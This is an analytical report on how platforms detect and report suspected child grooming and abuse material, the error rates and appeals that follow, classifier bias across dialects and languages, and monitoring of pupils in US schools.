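If the reviewer clears the user, he probably never learns that a stranger read his chats. If the reviewer confirms the flag, the company can suspend or ban him. He can then complain to the company, which the next section covers. He may not know that the company has also reported him to the authorities. Police have good reason to keep the report secret, since a suspect who knows about it has time to wipe his phone.

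US law requires American companies to report the suspected enticement of a child to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but doesn't require an employee to read the conversation first. By contrast, in the years for which companies have reported figures, the EU's Interim Regulation barred them from reporting grooming until a person had confirmed it.

A company that skips the human check saves money but can slow police investigations. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations* explains that NCMEC and American police need a warrant to open material that nobody at the company has looked at, and getting one can take days or weeks. The US constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so officers may look at what an employee has already seen.

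Meanwhile, the company keeps the evidence. The European Commission found that Google, Meta and LinkedIn keep detected CSAM for at most 12 months, and that Yubo usually keeps its moderation records for 12 months. In the United States, the REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to preserve reported material for a year. The previous requirement was 90 days, which could run out before an officer had read the report.

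### At NCMEC

The man's case reaches NCMEC as a CyberTipline report, one of 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public made about 170,000 of these, and companies made the rest. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters.

NCMEC first looks for urgent cases, using notices from companies, its own automatic alerts and staff who read chats and files. In 2025 it escalated about one report in every 400, or just over 53,000, because the case was urgent or a child faced immediate danger.

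It also sorts reports by how much police can do with them. A "referral" contains enough for police to act on, usually details of the user, images and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns an image that many people have already reported. In 2025, NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports as referrals and more than 4.5 million as informational. (These add up to more than the total received, perhaps because one report can go to several countries.)

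Finally, NCMEC tries to work out where the offence took place. In 2025, 77% of reports involved users outside the United States, 9% involved users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. NCMEC sends reports to police in 170 countries and territories. Reports about users in the United States go to regional task forces on internet crimes against children, or to federal agencies if the state is unknown.

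### With the police

National police open far fewer cases than the number of reports they receive. Denmark recorded 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Swedish police gave the European Commission two reasons for such a gap: one user can generate several reports, which police combine, and some reports describe conduct that isn't a crime under Swedish law. Neither reason means the reports were wrong.

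Another reason is a lack of time. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports that police had set aside, some of them from 2018. A child who was 13 when a company sent one of the 2018 reports would have been 18 by the time an officer opened it.

The companies' 12-month retention limits don't apply to the police, who keep their files under national law. Someone may therefore remain in police records after the police have closed their case without charge and the platform has deleted its copy.

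### Sharing the flag with other companies

The platform may also warn other companies about the man's account through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 28 technology companies and three financial institutions as members. They exchange "signals", which can be web addresses, hashes, keywords or account details. Lantern's database runs on a system that Meta built and donates.

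Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, and only 6,941 were about accounts. But account details made up 2,283 of the 2,375 grooming signals, because a groomer's main trace is the account they write from. Members reported acting on at least 31,504 accounts that year because of signals, in addition to any action the sending company had already taken.

One case shows why companies want to share signals. Twitch, a livestreaming service, reported a user to NCMEC and shared a signal about him. Meta used it to find the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys while posing on Instagram as a teenage girl. Public information suggested that he was head coach at a children's football academy in Britain. Police arrested him, and he was on bail when the Tech Coalition published the case.

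The same process can spread a mistake. To guard against this, Lantern requires a person to review each signal before a company uploads it. Companies that receive the signal must investigate for themselves and act only if they find a breach of their own rules. Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically. If the suspected offender is a child, members are expected to take extra care in deciding whether to share the signal, and to send it only to the company directly concerned.

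A reviewer who examines an account because another company flagged it, perhaps with a tag showing that it has been reported to the authorities, is likely to read an ambiguous chat less charitably than a reviewer who has had no such warning. An innocent person could also lose a payment account as well as a gaming account, since banks and payment firms receive these signals too.

Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so someone who wins an appeal depends on that company to do so. Members removed 453 signals about accounts in 2025. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a removed signal, so it can't tell how many of the 453 were mistakes and how many had reached the end of their retention period.

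### Why reports of grooming have multiplied

While grooming reports concerning the EU rose fourteenfold, reports of all kinds fell by more than a third:

| NCMEC reports concerning the EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 7,691 | 32,303 | 106,069 |
| All kinds | 1,503,431 | 1,343,857 | 950,817 |
| From chat, messaging and email services | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| From social media and gaming platforms | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 |

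Grooming's share of reports rose from one in 200 to one in nine. NCMEC attributes part of the overall fall in reports to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

Worldwide, reports of "online enticement" to NCMEC also rose in 2025, by 158% to 1.4 million. The category is broader than grooming. It covers anyone who communicates online with a person they believe to be a child, intending a sexual offence or abduction, so it includes people who were talking to decoys. More than 80,000 of the reports concerned sextortion, and in more than 800 an offender had travelled to meet a child.

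New reporting duties explain much of the recent rise in reports. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, requires companies to report enticement and child sex trafficking in the same way as CSAM. According to NCMEC, platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the Act. Trafficking is very unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years, and NCMEC says the Act has produced a more realistic count.

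KTLO's *Arkansas State Police urge online safety awareness as exploitation reports rise* (2026) lists 5,653 reports of enticement in the state in 2025, up 490%, and 391 sextortion cases, up 118%. The police, who receive these reports, linked the rise partly to the Act.

The Act can't explain the first jump in the European figures, though, because grooming reports had already quadrupled between 2022 and 2023. The most likely cause is better or wider detection by a few large companies, since a few companies send most reports. Smaller systems barely affect the total. Sentinel helped Roblox make 1,200 reports in the first half of 2025. Even if all of them were about enticement and another 1,200 followed in the second half, they would be under 0.2% of the year's enticement reports.

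Offending has probably increased as well. More than 5,700 victims reported directly to NCMEC in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024, and the Act does not require victims to report. Publicity may have prompted some of them to come forward. Reports of financial sextortion, in which offenders blackmail children for money, rose 37% to an average of 137 a day. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after being blackmailed this way. These increases are smaller than the 158% for enticement as a whole, so most of that rise seems to come from companies finding and reporting more of the enticement that was already happening.

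### What police say about the reports

In March 2026, during New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms, state officials testified that many of Meta's tips were "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, responded by blaming federal reporting law for the number of tips. Sinha has a point, because a company can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much. Its lawyers will therefore prefer to report doubtful cases.

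The New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* reports an eventual judgment of $942 million against the company. The state's claims were about the design of Meta's products and its deceptive statements, so the judgment doesn't settle the argument about tips.

NCMEC has made a similar complaint about the whole industry. It wrote to Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that millions of reports lack basic information and waste limited police resources. Grassley then opened an inquiry into Meta, Amazon AI Services, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, X.AI, Grindr and Roblox. These eight companies submitted more than 17 million reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*.

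In the most extreme case, Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected CSAM in data used to train AI models. NCMEC said that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" (Washington Times, 2026). Amazon may well have identified the images correctly, but its reports named no suspect, victim or place. A detector with high precision can therefore still produce reports that investigators can't use.

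Reports about conversations often give NCMEC too little information to tell where the offence happened, even though there is an account at each end of the chat. In 2025 this was true of more than a tenth of all industry reports, and of more than half the reports from some companies, including Grindr, Zoom, the social app Wizz and Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools. NCMEC also faulted Meta for failing to act when children contemplated suicide in chat logs. The worst effect of overload is that a child who needs help that day waits in the same queue as a million reports that lead nowhere.

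According to a later release from the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC told Grassley that each of the companies had worked to "significantly improve" its reports and that police were receiving more they could act on. Grassley had an interest in announcing a success, but the judgement came from NCMEC, which had made the original complaint. The improvement suggests that much of the problem lay in how companies filled in their reports, which is easier to fix than a classifier.

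### Do the reports rescue children and convict offenders?

Some reports clearly lead police to act. In one Lantern case, Meta reported a 13-year-old girl in Brazil whom it suspected of sharing CSAM and abusing an infant sibling. Brazilian police raided the address during a live call and rescued the infant. But Meta apparently noticed the girl because of the material she seemed to be distributing, and the Tech Coalition doesn't explain how Twitch first noticed the football coach. Neither case shows that a text classifier started an investigation.

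The Interim Regulation was supposed to supply better evidence, by requiring EU member states to count the children identified and the offenders convicted as a result of companies' scanning. The European Commission concluded that the countries' data are too fragmentary to give a reliable total for either. The figures for children identified in 2024 show why:

| Country | Reports recorded | Children identified | What the count of children covers |
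|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 | 19,344 | All investigations, possibly including some with no link to the internet |
| Finland | 13,954 | 1,045 | Cases that staff labelled by hand as online abuse, probably an undercount |
| Sweden | 23,834 | 118 | Cases that led to a police report, including children found through chat logs |
| Denmark | 10,918 | 105 | Children in the police case system, provisional |
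| Austria | 18,276 | 6 | Only children identified from NCMEC reports |

The national counts add up to 22,473 children across the EU, but Germany accounts for 86% of them, and it can't tell how many of its cases began with a company's report. Even the number of reports is uncertain. NCMEC sent Greece 16,737 reports in 2024, but Greece recorded 123.

Austria's figure is the closest to what the law asked for, and it is low, at six children from more than 18,000 reports. The other reports aren't necessarily false. Many concern images that have circulated for years, often of children in other countries, and a man caught with such images may have no victim whom Austrian police could identify. Sweden's count rose from 3 children in 2022 to 28 and then 118. It is the only national figure that explicitly includes children whom police found through chat logs, so it is the closest the data comes to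 evidence that reading conversations helps. Italy identified 135 victims of grooming in 2024 but didn't record how each case began.

The figures for convictions are weaker still, since only Sweden and Estonia confirmed that theirs resulted from NCMEC reports. Sweden had 123 convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, while Estonia had 1, 13 and 4. The Swedish decline probably reflects the time courts take, since Sweden counts only final judgments. Over the three years, Sweden received about 63,000 reports and had 232 convictions.

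The Commission inferred from all this that companies' reports had helped to identify "a significant number of victims". That is a fair reading of the national figures, which include children whom police would probably not have found otherwise. But the figures don't show how many victims police found because software had flagged a conversation, and the Commission doesn't separate text from images in any of its figures on outcomes.

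### Chatbots

Companies that run chatbots now send reports to NCMEC too. There may be no child in these conversations, and the user may be uploading abuse images, asking for new ones or describing a real child. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026, about 700 a day. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one piece of content, so this is not a count of offenders. NCMEC listed Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI's companion chatbots, and X.AI, which makes Grok, among the companies whose reports mostly lacked a location in 2025, though X.AI's reports improved early in 2026.

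OpenAI tells users more about a flag than most platforms do. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced in November 2026 that OpenAI would interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), someone who tries to find abusive material gets a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to a longer suspension, a closed account or a report to the authorities. A user who triggers the warning by mistake learns of the flag and loses access for a day, but keeps the account.

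OpenAI has also joined Lantern, so a flag in a chatbot conversation can now prompt a game company or a payment firm to investigate the same person. OpenAI also reports users for reasons other than child abuse. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), an article mainly about violent conversations, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison.

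## Who is wrongly flagged or accused, and can they put it right?

People come under false suspicion in three ways. Software or a reviewer may misread something harmless. The material may be real abuse posted by someone other than the account's owner. Or a company may report conduct that is lawful where the user lives. A better classifier would mainly reduce the misreadings.

### Harmless material mistaken for abuse

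The best-known case concerns photographs. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Analysts can usually judge an image without knowing its context, but these were innocent because of their context.

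In August 2025, the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* described complaints from people whom Meta had banned from Instagram and Facebook, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people had contacted the BBC. One was "Lucia", a 21-year-old Texan who hopes to work in juvenile justice. Instagram suspended her for just over two weeks without telling her which post had prompted this. She guessed that the software had mistaken her and a friend, also 21, for children in a picture of them in bikini tops. Instagram restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised the case with Meta.

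Instagram banned "Ryan", a former teacher in London, in May after accusing him of child sexual exploitation, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram apologised and restored his account at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him. He feared the police would come to his door.

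CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* reports that Instagram disabled the business account of Talon Doak, a Calgary music producer, citing child exploitation. He appealed immediately, but about 130 days later he had received no reply.

Meta admitted to wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. The complaints to the BBC don't show how widespread the problem was, because they came from people who chose to get in touch. Some of these people had lost accounts for other reasons, such as cybersecurity, and some may have broken the rules. But Meta's reversals confirm that it made at least some mistakes, and it often reversed bans only after a journalist had asked.

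### Real abuse, wrong person

In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. Vera Wilde's article in Internet Policy Review attributes the figure to Markus Hartmann, who heads the state's central cybercrime unit. Criminals had hijacked their accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post abuse material. The software flagged the posts, and the reports named the accounts' owners.

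The detectors made no mistake in these cases. Each flag would count as a true positive, so a company could report 100% precision while sending the police the names of thousands of innocent people. It might help to check who was using the account, such as whether someone had just logged in from a new country or changed the password.

Prosecutors had to read every referral before they could drop it. The unit's 13 prosecutors for this work completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, or more than 1,100 each. Innocent people whose accounts had been stolen depended on someone in that office having time to notice the theft.

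Hijacking can happen on a large scale. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, mentions that hackers attacked 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026 through a flaw in Meta's customer-service chatbot. It doesn't mention abuse material, but a criminal could use a stolen account to post such material under someone else's name.

### Lawful conduct reported as a crime

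Germany's federal criminal police office, the BKA, receives NCMEC's reports about users in the country and finds that about half don't describe a crime under German law.

| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant | Not criminally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 90,951 (50.4%) |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 99,375 (48.3%) |

The 2024 figures come from a joint release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). For 2023, a document of the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives the number of relevant reports, and the European Commission gives the total. The share of relevant reports has hardly changed since. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June 2026 that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day, about half of them not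 criminally relevant.

Meister calls these false reports, and so does Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, who said that they intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. The term fits from the user's point of view, since in 2024 companies sent the authorities reports about some 270 people or incidents a day that turned out not to involve a crime. But such a report doesn't always mean that the detector made an error, because conduct that breaks American law or a company's rules can be lawful in Germany, as it can in Sweden. The police figures don't separate these cases from detection errors, or text from images.

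Even a criminally relevant report often goes no further. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said the office had passed cases to state authorities 16,000 times in 2024, about once for every 13 reports. Police in other countries combine several reports about one user, which probably also explains part of the difference between reports and cases in Germany.

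The police also make automated errors. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, describes how the BKA urgently asked the hosting company Flokinet in 2025 to delete two videos that it said were child abuse material. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer working on film music, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. YouTube hosted both videos, and the Flokinet page that had linked to them had already been offline for half a year.

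Flokinet pointed this out within two hours. The BKA withdrew the request on the Thursday of that week, after Meister had sent it questions. Apparently nobody had looked at the videos. The BKA explained that it automatically collects links from seized criminal platforms and asks companies to delete the material, so a link to something lawful can be included by mistake.

### Images or text?

Most of the documented cases involve images, or posts that nobody has identified:

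| Case | What led to the accusation | Who found the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Father in San Francisco | Photographs | Police, but Google kept the account closed |
| "Lucia" | Unknown, possibly a photograph | Meta, after the BBC asked |
| "Ryan" | Unknown | Meta, after more than two months |
| 2,300 referrals in North Rhine-Westphalia | Abuse material posted from hijacked accounts | Prosecutors |
| Half of NCMEC's reports to Germany | Mixed, with no separate count for text | The BKA |
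| Flokinet | Links to two videos | The BKA, after a journalist asked |

None of these people is known to have come under suspicion because a classifier misread a conversation. That is weak evidence that text detectors rarely flag innocent people. Few companies scan private text for grooming, and a user whom a moderator clears never learns of the flag, so he has no reason to complain. Someone Instagram bans without explanation can't tell whether a photograph or a message led to the ban.

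Yubo's figures are the closest available for text, since most of its EU suspensions in 2023 were for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child. It received 1,159 complaints that year and restored about 50 accounts. Its moderators had already dismissed a fifth of the software's grooming flags, so human review before a ban probably corrected many more mistakes than appeals did.

### What successful appeals measure

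The Interim Regulation requires companies to let users complain, and the European Commission has published the outcomes for 2023 and 2024. Most of these cases concern images and videos.

| Company and year | Items or accounts affected | Appeals | Reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | 3.6 million items | about 254,500 | about 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | 1.5 million items | about 76,900 | about 1,800 | 2.3% |
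| Google, 2023 | 635 accounts reported | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 503 accounts reported | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 7,720 accounts | 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% |
| Yubo, 2024 | 4,484 cases | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Meta reports an error ratio, which is the number of reversals divided by the number of items it acted on. It was 0.32% for 2023 and 0.12% for 2024.

A wrong decision enters this ratio only if the user appeals and Meta then agrees. Suppose that w is the share of Meta's decisions that were wrong, a is the share of those that users appealed, and s is the share of those appeals that succeeded. Then

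reported error ratio = w × a × s

Neither a, the share of wronged users who appealed, nor s, the share of those appeals that succeeded, can be more than 1, so the reported ratio can't be higher than the true one. If half of the wronged users appealed and half of those won, the true ratio for 2023 would be four times the reported one, or about 1.3%. If only a tenth appealed and half of those won, it would be 6.4%. This assumes that Meta's reversals were correct. If Meta sometimes restored real abuse material by mistake, the ratio would be slightly too high, though it has strong reasons to avoid doing so.

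Ryan's case shows how s falls below 1. After the moderator upheld his ban in June, it would have counted as a correct decision, and it would still count as one if he had then given up. As for a, some people don't appeal because they don't care about the account, and others because they don't want to discuss an accusation of child abuse with anyone.

A rough alternative is to treat the people who appealed as typical of everyone affected. The error ratio for 2023 would then be the share of appeals that succeeded, 4.6%, or about 164,000 items rather than 11,600. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, which makes 4.6% too high, but wrongly rejected appeals make it too low. These figures don't show which effect is larger.

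The drop in Meta's ratio between the two years is also hard to interpret. Users appealed 7.1% of the items in 2023 and 5.1% in 2024, when they won half as often. Meta may have made fewer mistakes or become less willing to reverse its decisions.

Google's figures show how much error rates depend on the method. In 2024 it reported an error ratio of 0.54%, the share of hash matches that its reviewers didn't confirm. It also restored 19 accounts that year, equal to 3.8% of the 503 accounts it reported to NCMEC. The two percentages measure different things, and Google may have suspended accounts that it didn't report. But the 0.54% leaves out classifiers that look for new material, such as the San Francisco father's photographs. People also seem more likely to appeal the loss of a Google account, with appeals equal to more than 40% of the accounts reported.

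LinkedIn reported an error ratio of 0% for both years, but it calculated this by dividing zero reversals by zero appeals, which is undefined.

Even low ratios can mean many people when a company acts on a large scale. Meta (2026) announced in December that it had removed over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. If 0.12% of those removals were mistakes, that would be about 2,200 accounts, and at 2.3% it would be about 41,000. The real number could lie outside this range, because both percentages come from scanning for abuse images and many sextortion accounts are fakes with no innocent owner.

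A company could estimate how often it makes errors by having different reviewers recheck a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed. This would cost far less than rechecking every decision, and the result wouldn't depend on which users persist with an appeal.

### What happens when someone appeals

An appeal can correct a mistake only if it adds something the original decision lacked, such as the user's explanation or the judgement of someone who thinks differently. The Instagram users had trouble explaining themselves because they didn't know which post was in question.

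Similar software may also have handled their appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, writes that AI often does this. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over more of its moderation. According to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), a Ukrainian report, the company promised that people would still make the final decisions on appeals.

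Camille Hanson's appeal suggests that this promise may do little for users. According to 凤凰网科技, Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta marked the accounts for deletion that month over supposed fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for better explanations of bans and human review of appeals.

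Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than its human staff and find 10% more violations. He added that older AI tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times had asked about. The comparison with human staff is the company's own and covers moderation in general, so it is weak evidence about child-safety cases. The new tools may well be better on average, but that doesn't help someone in Hanson's position. If the program that reviews an appeal makes the same mistakes as the one that imposed the ban, it will uphold a wrongful ban, however rare such mistakes are.

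In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised Meta's process for banning accounts. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports the board's "due process concerns", and according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026), the board saw "serious questions" in the way Meta deactivates accounts. Meta doesn't have to follow the board's recommendations.

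If an appeal fails, users in the EU can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, usually for a small fee, while the platform bears most of the cost. The platform must cooperate but doesn't have to accept the result, so a user may still have to sue. InternetUA reports that the German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about online platforms in 2025, most commonly about accounts restricted without proper reasons, and opened 26 proceedings. None of the five companies that report to the European Commission knew of any user who had complained to a judicial authority in 2023 or 2024.

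Winning an appeal gets the account back, but it doesn't by itself withdraw a report that the company has already sent to NCMEC.

### Whose speech the detectors misread

These errors affect some groups more than others. For bullying and abuse, the earliest well-known evidence concerns African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, found that widely used datasets tended to link features of this dialect with offensive labels and that models trained on the data learned the link. Sabadin and colleagues report that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data.

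In 2022 Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic, and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would therefore tend to flag Black users' ordinary posts and miss abuse aimed at them.

Gay and transgender users have reported similar problems. In a 2021 study, Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues ran a widely used toxicity classifier on tweets by prominent American drag queens, and many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens used mock insults to show affection and to practice coping with hostility, but the classifier scored these insults as hostile. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta's unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, and that critics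 accuse the company of censorship. The article lists cases but does not compare rates. To show bias, someone would have to compare how often Meta wrongly bans these accounts and similar accounts with other politics, and only Meta has the data.

#### Five systems in eleven languages

Sap's findings are about models that are now old. In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three language models trained to judge whether text is safe (two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard). They used hate speech because native speakers have written or checked test sentences for it in eleven languages.

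For each language they took two sets of sentences. One had 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The other had 138 to 145 hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults. They measured each system by the chance that it gives a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. The word list gives no score, so they used its average success rate on the two sets, which amounts to the same measure for yes-or-no answers. For comparison, they calculated the same average for individual native speakers.

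In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points out of 100. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth, PolyGuard in Dutch, was only narrowly an exception. English had the strictest standard, but without it the system still did reliably worse in 46 of 50 combinations.

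The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | | Word list | Qwen3Guard, larger version | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Harmless sentences flagged | 52.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| | Hateful sentences missed | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | Harmless sentences flagged | 4.3% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| | Hateful sentences missed | 100% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Harmless sentences flagged | 0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |
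| | Hateful sentences missed | 100% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

The word list never flags a harmless Hindi sentence because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the sentences, so nothing matches. A company that published only its false alarms would conclude that Hindi speakers are treated most fairly. Error ratios based on appeals have the same weakness, because a detector that can't process a language will generate hardly any appeals in it.

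PolyGuard flagged harmless sentences most often in Arabic. It also missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi written in Latin letters. Sabadin and colleagues present this as one system failing the same language in both directions. The difference in missed hate is larger than chance would produce, but the differences between languages in false alarms could be due to chance, so another test might not find the most false alarms in Arabic.

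The larger Qwen3Guard model scored higher overall than the smaller one, but its scores were more uneven across languages. In nine languages it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the smaller model and about 0.90 for native speakers. In Arabic it scored only 0.59, against 0.55 for the smaller model, and in Hindi both scored 0.54.

#### Words or actions

Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrong flags and missed harm have the same cause, which is that these systems classify a message by what it looks like when they should classify it by what it does. A system that associates harm with certain words flags people who use those words innocently and misses harm expressed without them. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces wrong flags against speakers of a dialect but leaves them less protected from abuse.

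A lack of training data seems to explain some wrongful flags. In an earlier test by other researchers, four systems wrongly treated most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because they had learned from many examples of innocent swearing and few of slurs used with affection. But a lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the best-documented bias against a dialect concerns a variety of English, the language with the most training data.

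From this the researchers predict that a system which recognises actions, such as asking a child to keep a secret, would work more evenly across languages, because the actions are the same everywhere even though the words differ. Their experiment doesn't test this prediction. It shows that five existing systems fall short, and a system can fall short because it is small or badly trained. The larger Qwen3Guard closed nearly two thirds of the gap to native speakers in nine languages with the same basic approach, which suggests that ordinary improvements can do a lot to teach a model to recognise the actions in messages.

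Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is untested for grooming, and they know of no public dataset in any language that pairs a groomer's message with the same words from someone innocent. Their account of what groomers do rests mostly on English chats with decoys. They also tested the five systems on invented sentences, and the three language models were built to screen requests to chatbots. All three researchers declare ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors of the kind they recommend.

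They also point out a drawback of their approach. A program that judges what a message does needs information about who is writing and what came before, so it has to process more of everyone's private conversations.

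## Do people speak less freely when their messages are monitored?

Wrongful bans and reports harm people whom software has flagged, but monitoring may also change the behavior of people who are never flagged. In what is called the chilling effect, people hold back lawful speech because they know or suspect that someone is watching, whether or not anyone punishes them.

Monitoring has a chilling effect when, for example, a pupil starts to look up the symptoms of depression on a school laptop, remembers that the school monitors it, and closes the page. Nobody will call her to the office, but she has gone without information she wanted. If another pupil deletes a threat for the same reason, that isn't a chilling effect, because the school bought the software to prevent threats. Pupils who don't know about the monitoring write as before, however much the software records.

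It is hard to prove that monitoring makes people speak less freely, because the evidence consists of things they did not write. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) reviews decades of doubt about this effect. The US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to army surveillance in 1972 because the complainants could show no specific harm, and in 2013 it called similar fears "too speculative". The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that if a court takes people's word that surveillance silenced them, anyone can claim it, but if it demands better proof, people will often be unable to produce it. Other researchers expected any effect to fade as people got used to being watched.

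### How schools monitor pupils

American schools are the most direct case, because most pupils there know about the monitoring and the people who read the alerts have power over them. *Hand in hand* reports surveys carried out in mid-2025 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for digital rights. In these surveys, 89% of teachers and 87% of high-school pupils said their school monitored pupils' online activity, but only half of parents did. These figures include schools where teachers only watch pupils' screens in class, so fewer schools will have software that reads everything pupils write. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it continued outside school hours and 29% said it covered pupils' own devices.

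About 1,500 school districts use software from the company Gaggle, covering roughly 6 million pupils, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle works at all hours, scanning what pupils search for or write on a school laptop or on any device where they have logged in to a school account. When its algorithm finds possible signs of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. If they think the matter may be serious, they alert the school. In an emergency they phone, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the pupil. GoGuardian, Securly, Bark and Lightspeed Systems sell competing products.

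The software can also detect text that a pupil types and then deletes. At a Florida arts school that was trying out Lightspeed's product, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and deleted it. A pupil who reported on the case for the school newspaper said that staff took the two away about five minutes later.

### False alarms, arrests and exposed records

Vendors don't publish their rates of false alerts, but a few districts keep their own records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, found through a records request that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials dismissed almost two thirds of them as non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, so the alerts' precision was a little over a third. If Gaggle's reviewers had screened the alerts as usual, that was the precision after a human check.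 Yubo's moderators dismissed 13% of its software's grooming flags in 2024, and nobody had screened those flags beforehand.

Gaggle flagged one Lawrence pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class's pictures as possible nudity and deleted them from the pupils' online storage. Pupils who had kept copies showed that the pictures were harmless. The district later adjusted the settings.

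Alerts are common enough for most pupils to hear about them. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, or about 10% of the district. At one arts school, it flagged about one in four. If the district's rate stayed the same, between 10% and 40% of pupils would be flagged over four years, depending on how often the same pupils were flagged again.

Vancouver also exposed what its pupils had written. When reporters asked what kinds of writing set off alerts, officials sent them links to almost 3,500 screenshots and documents, with names. Anyone with a link could open it. Pupils had written about suicide, addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak. At least six had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender. The district apologised. Gaggle now requires a login for links more than 72 hours old, but leaves newer ones open because emergency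 contacts often open them on their phones at night.

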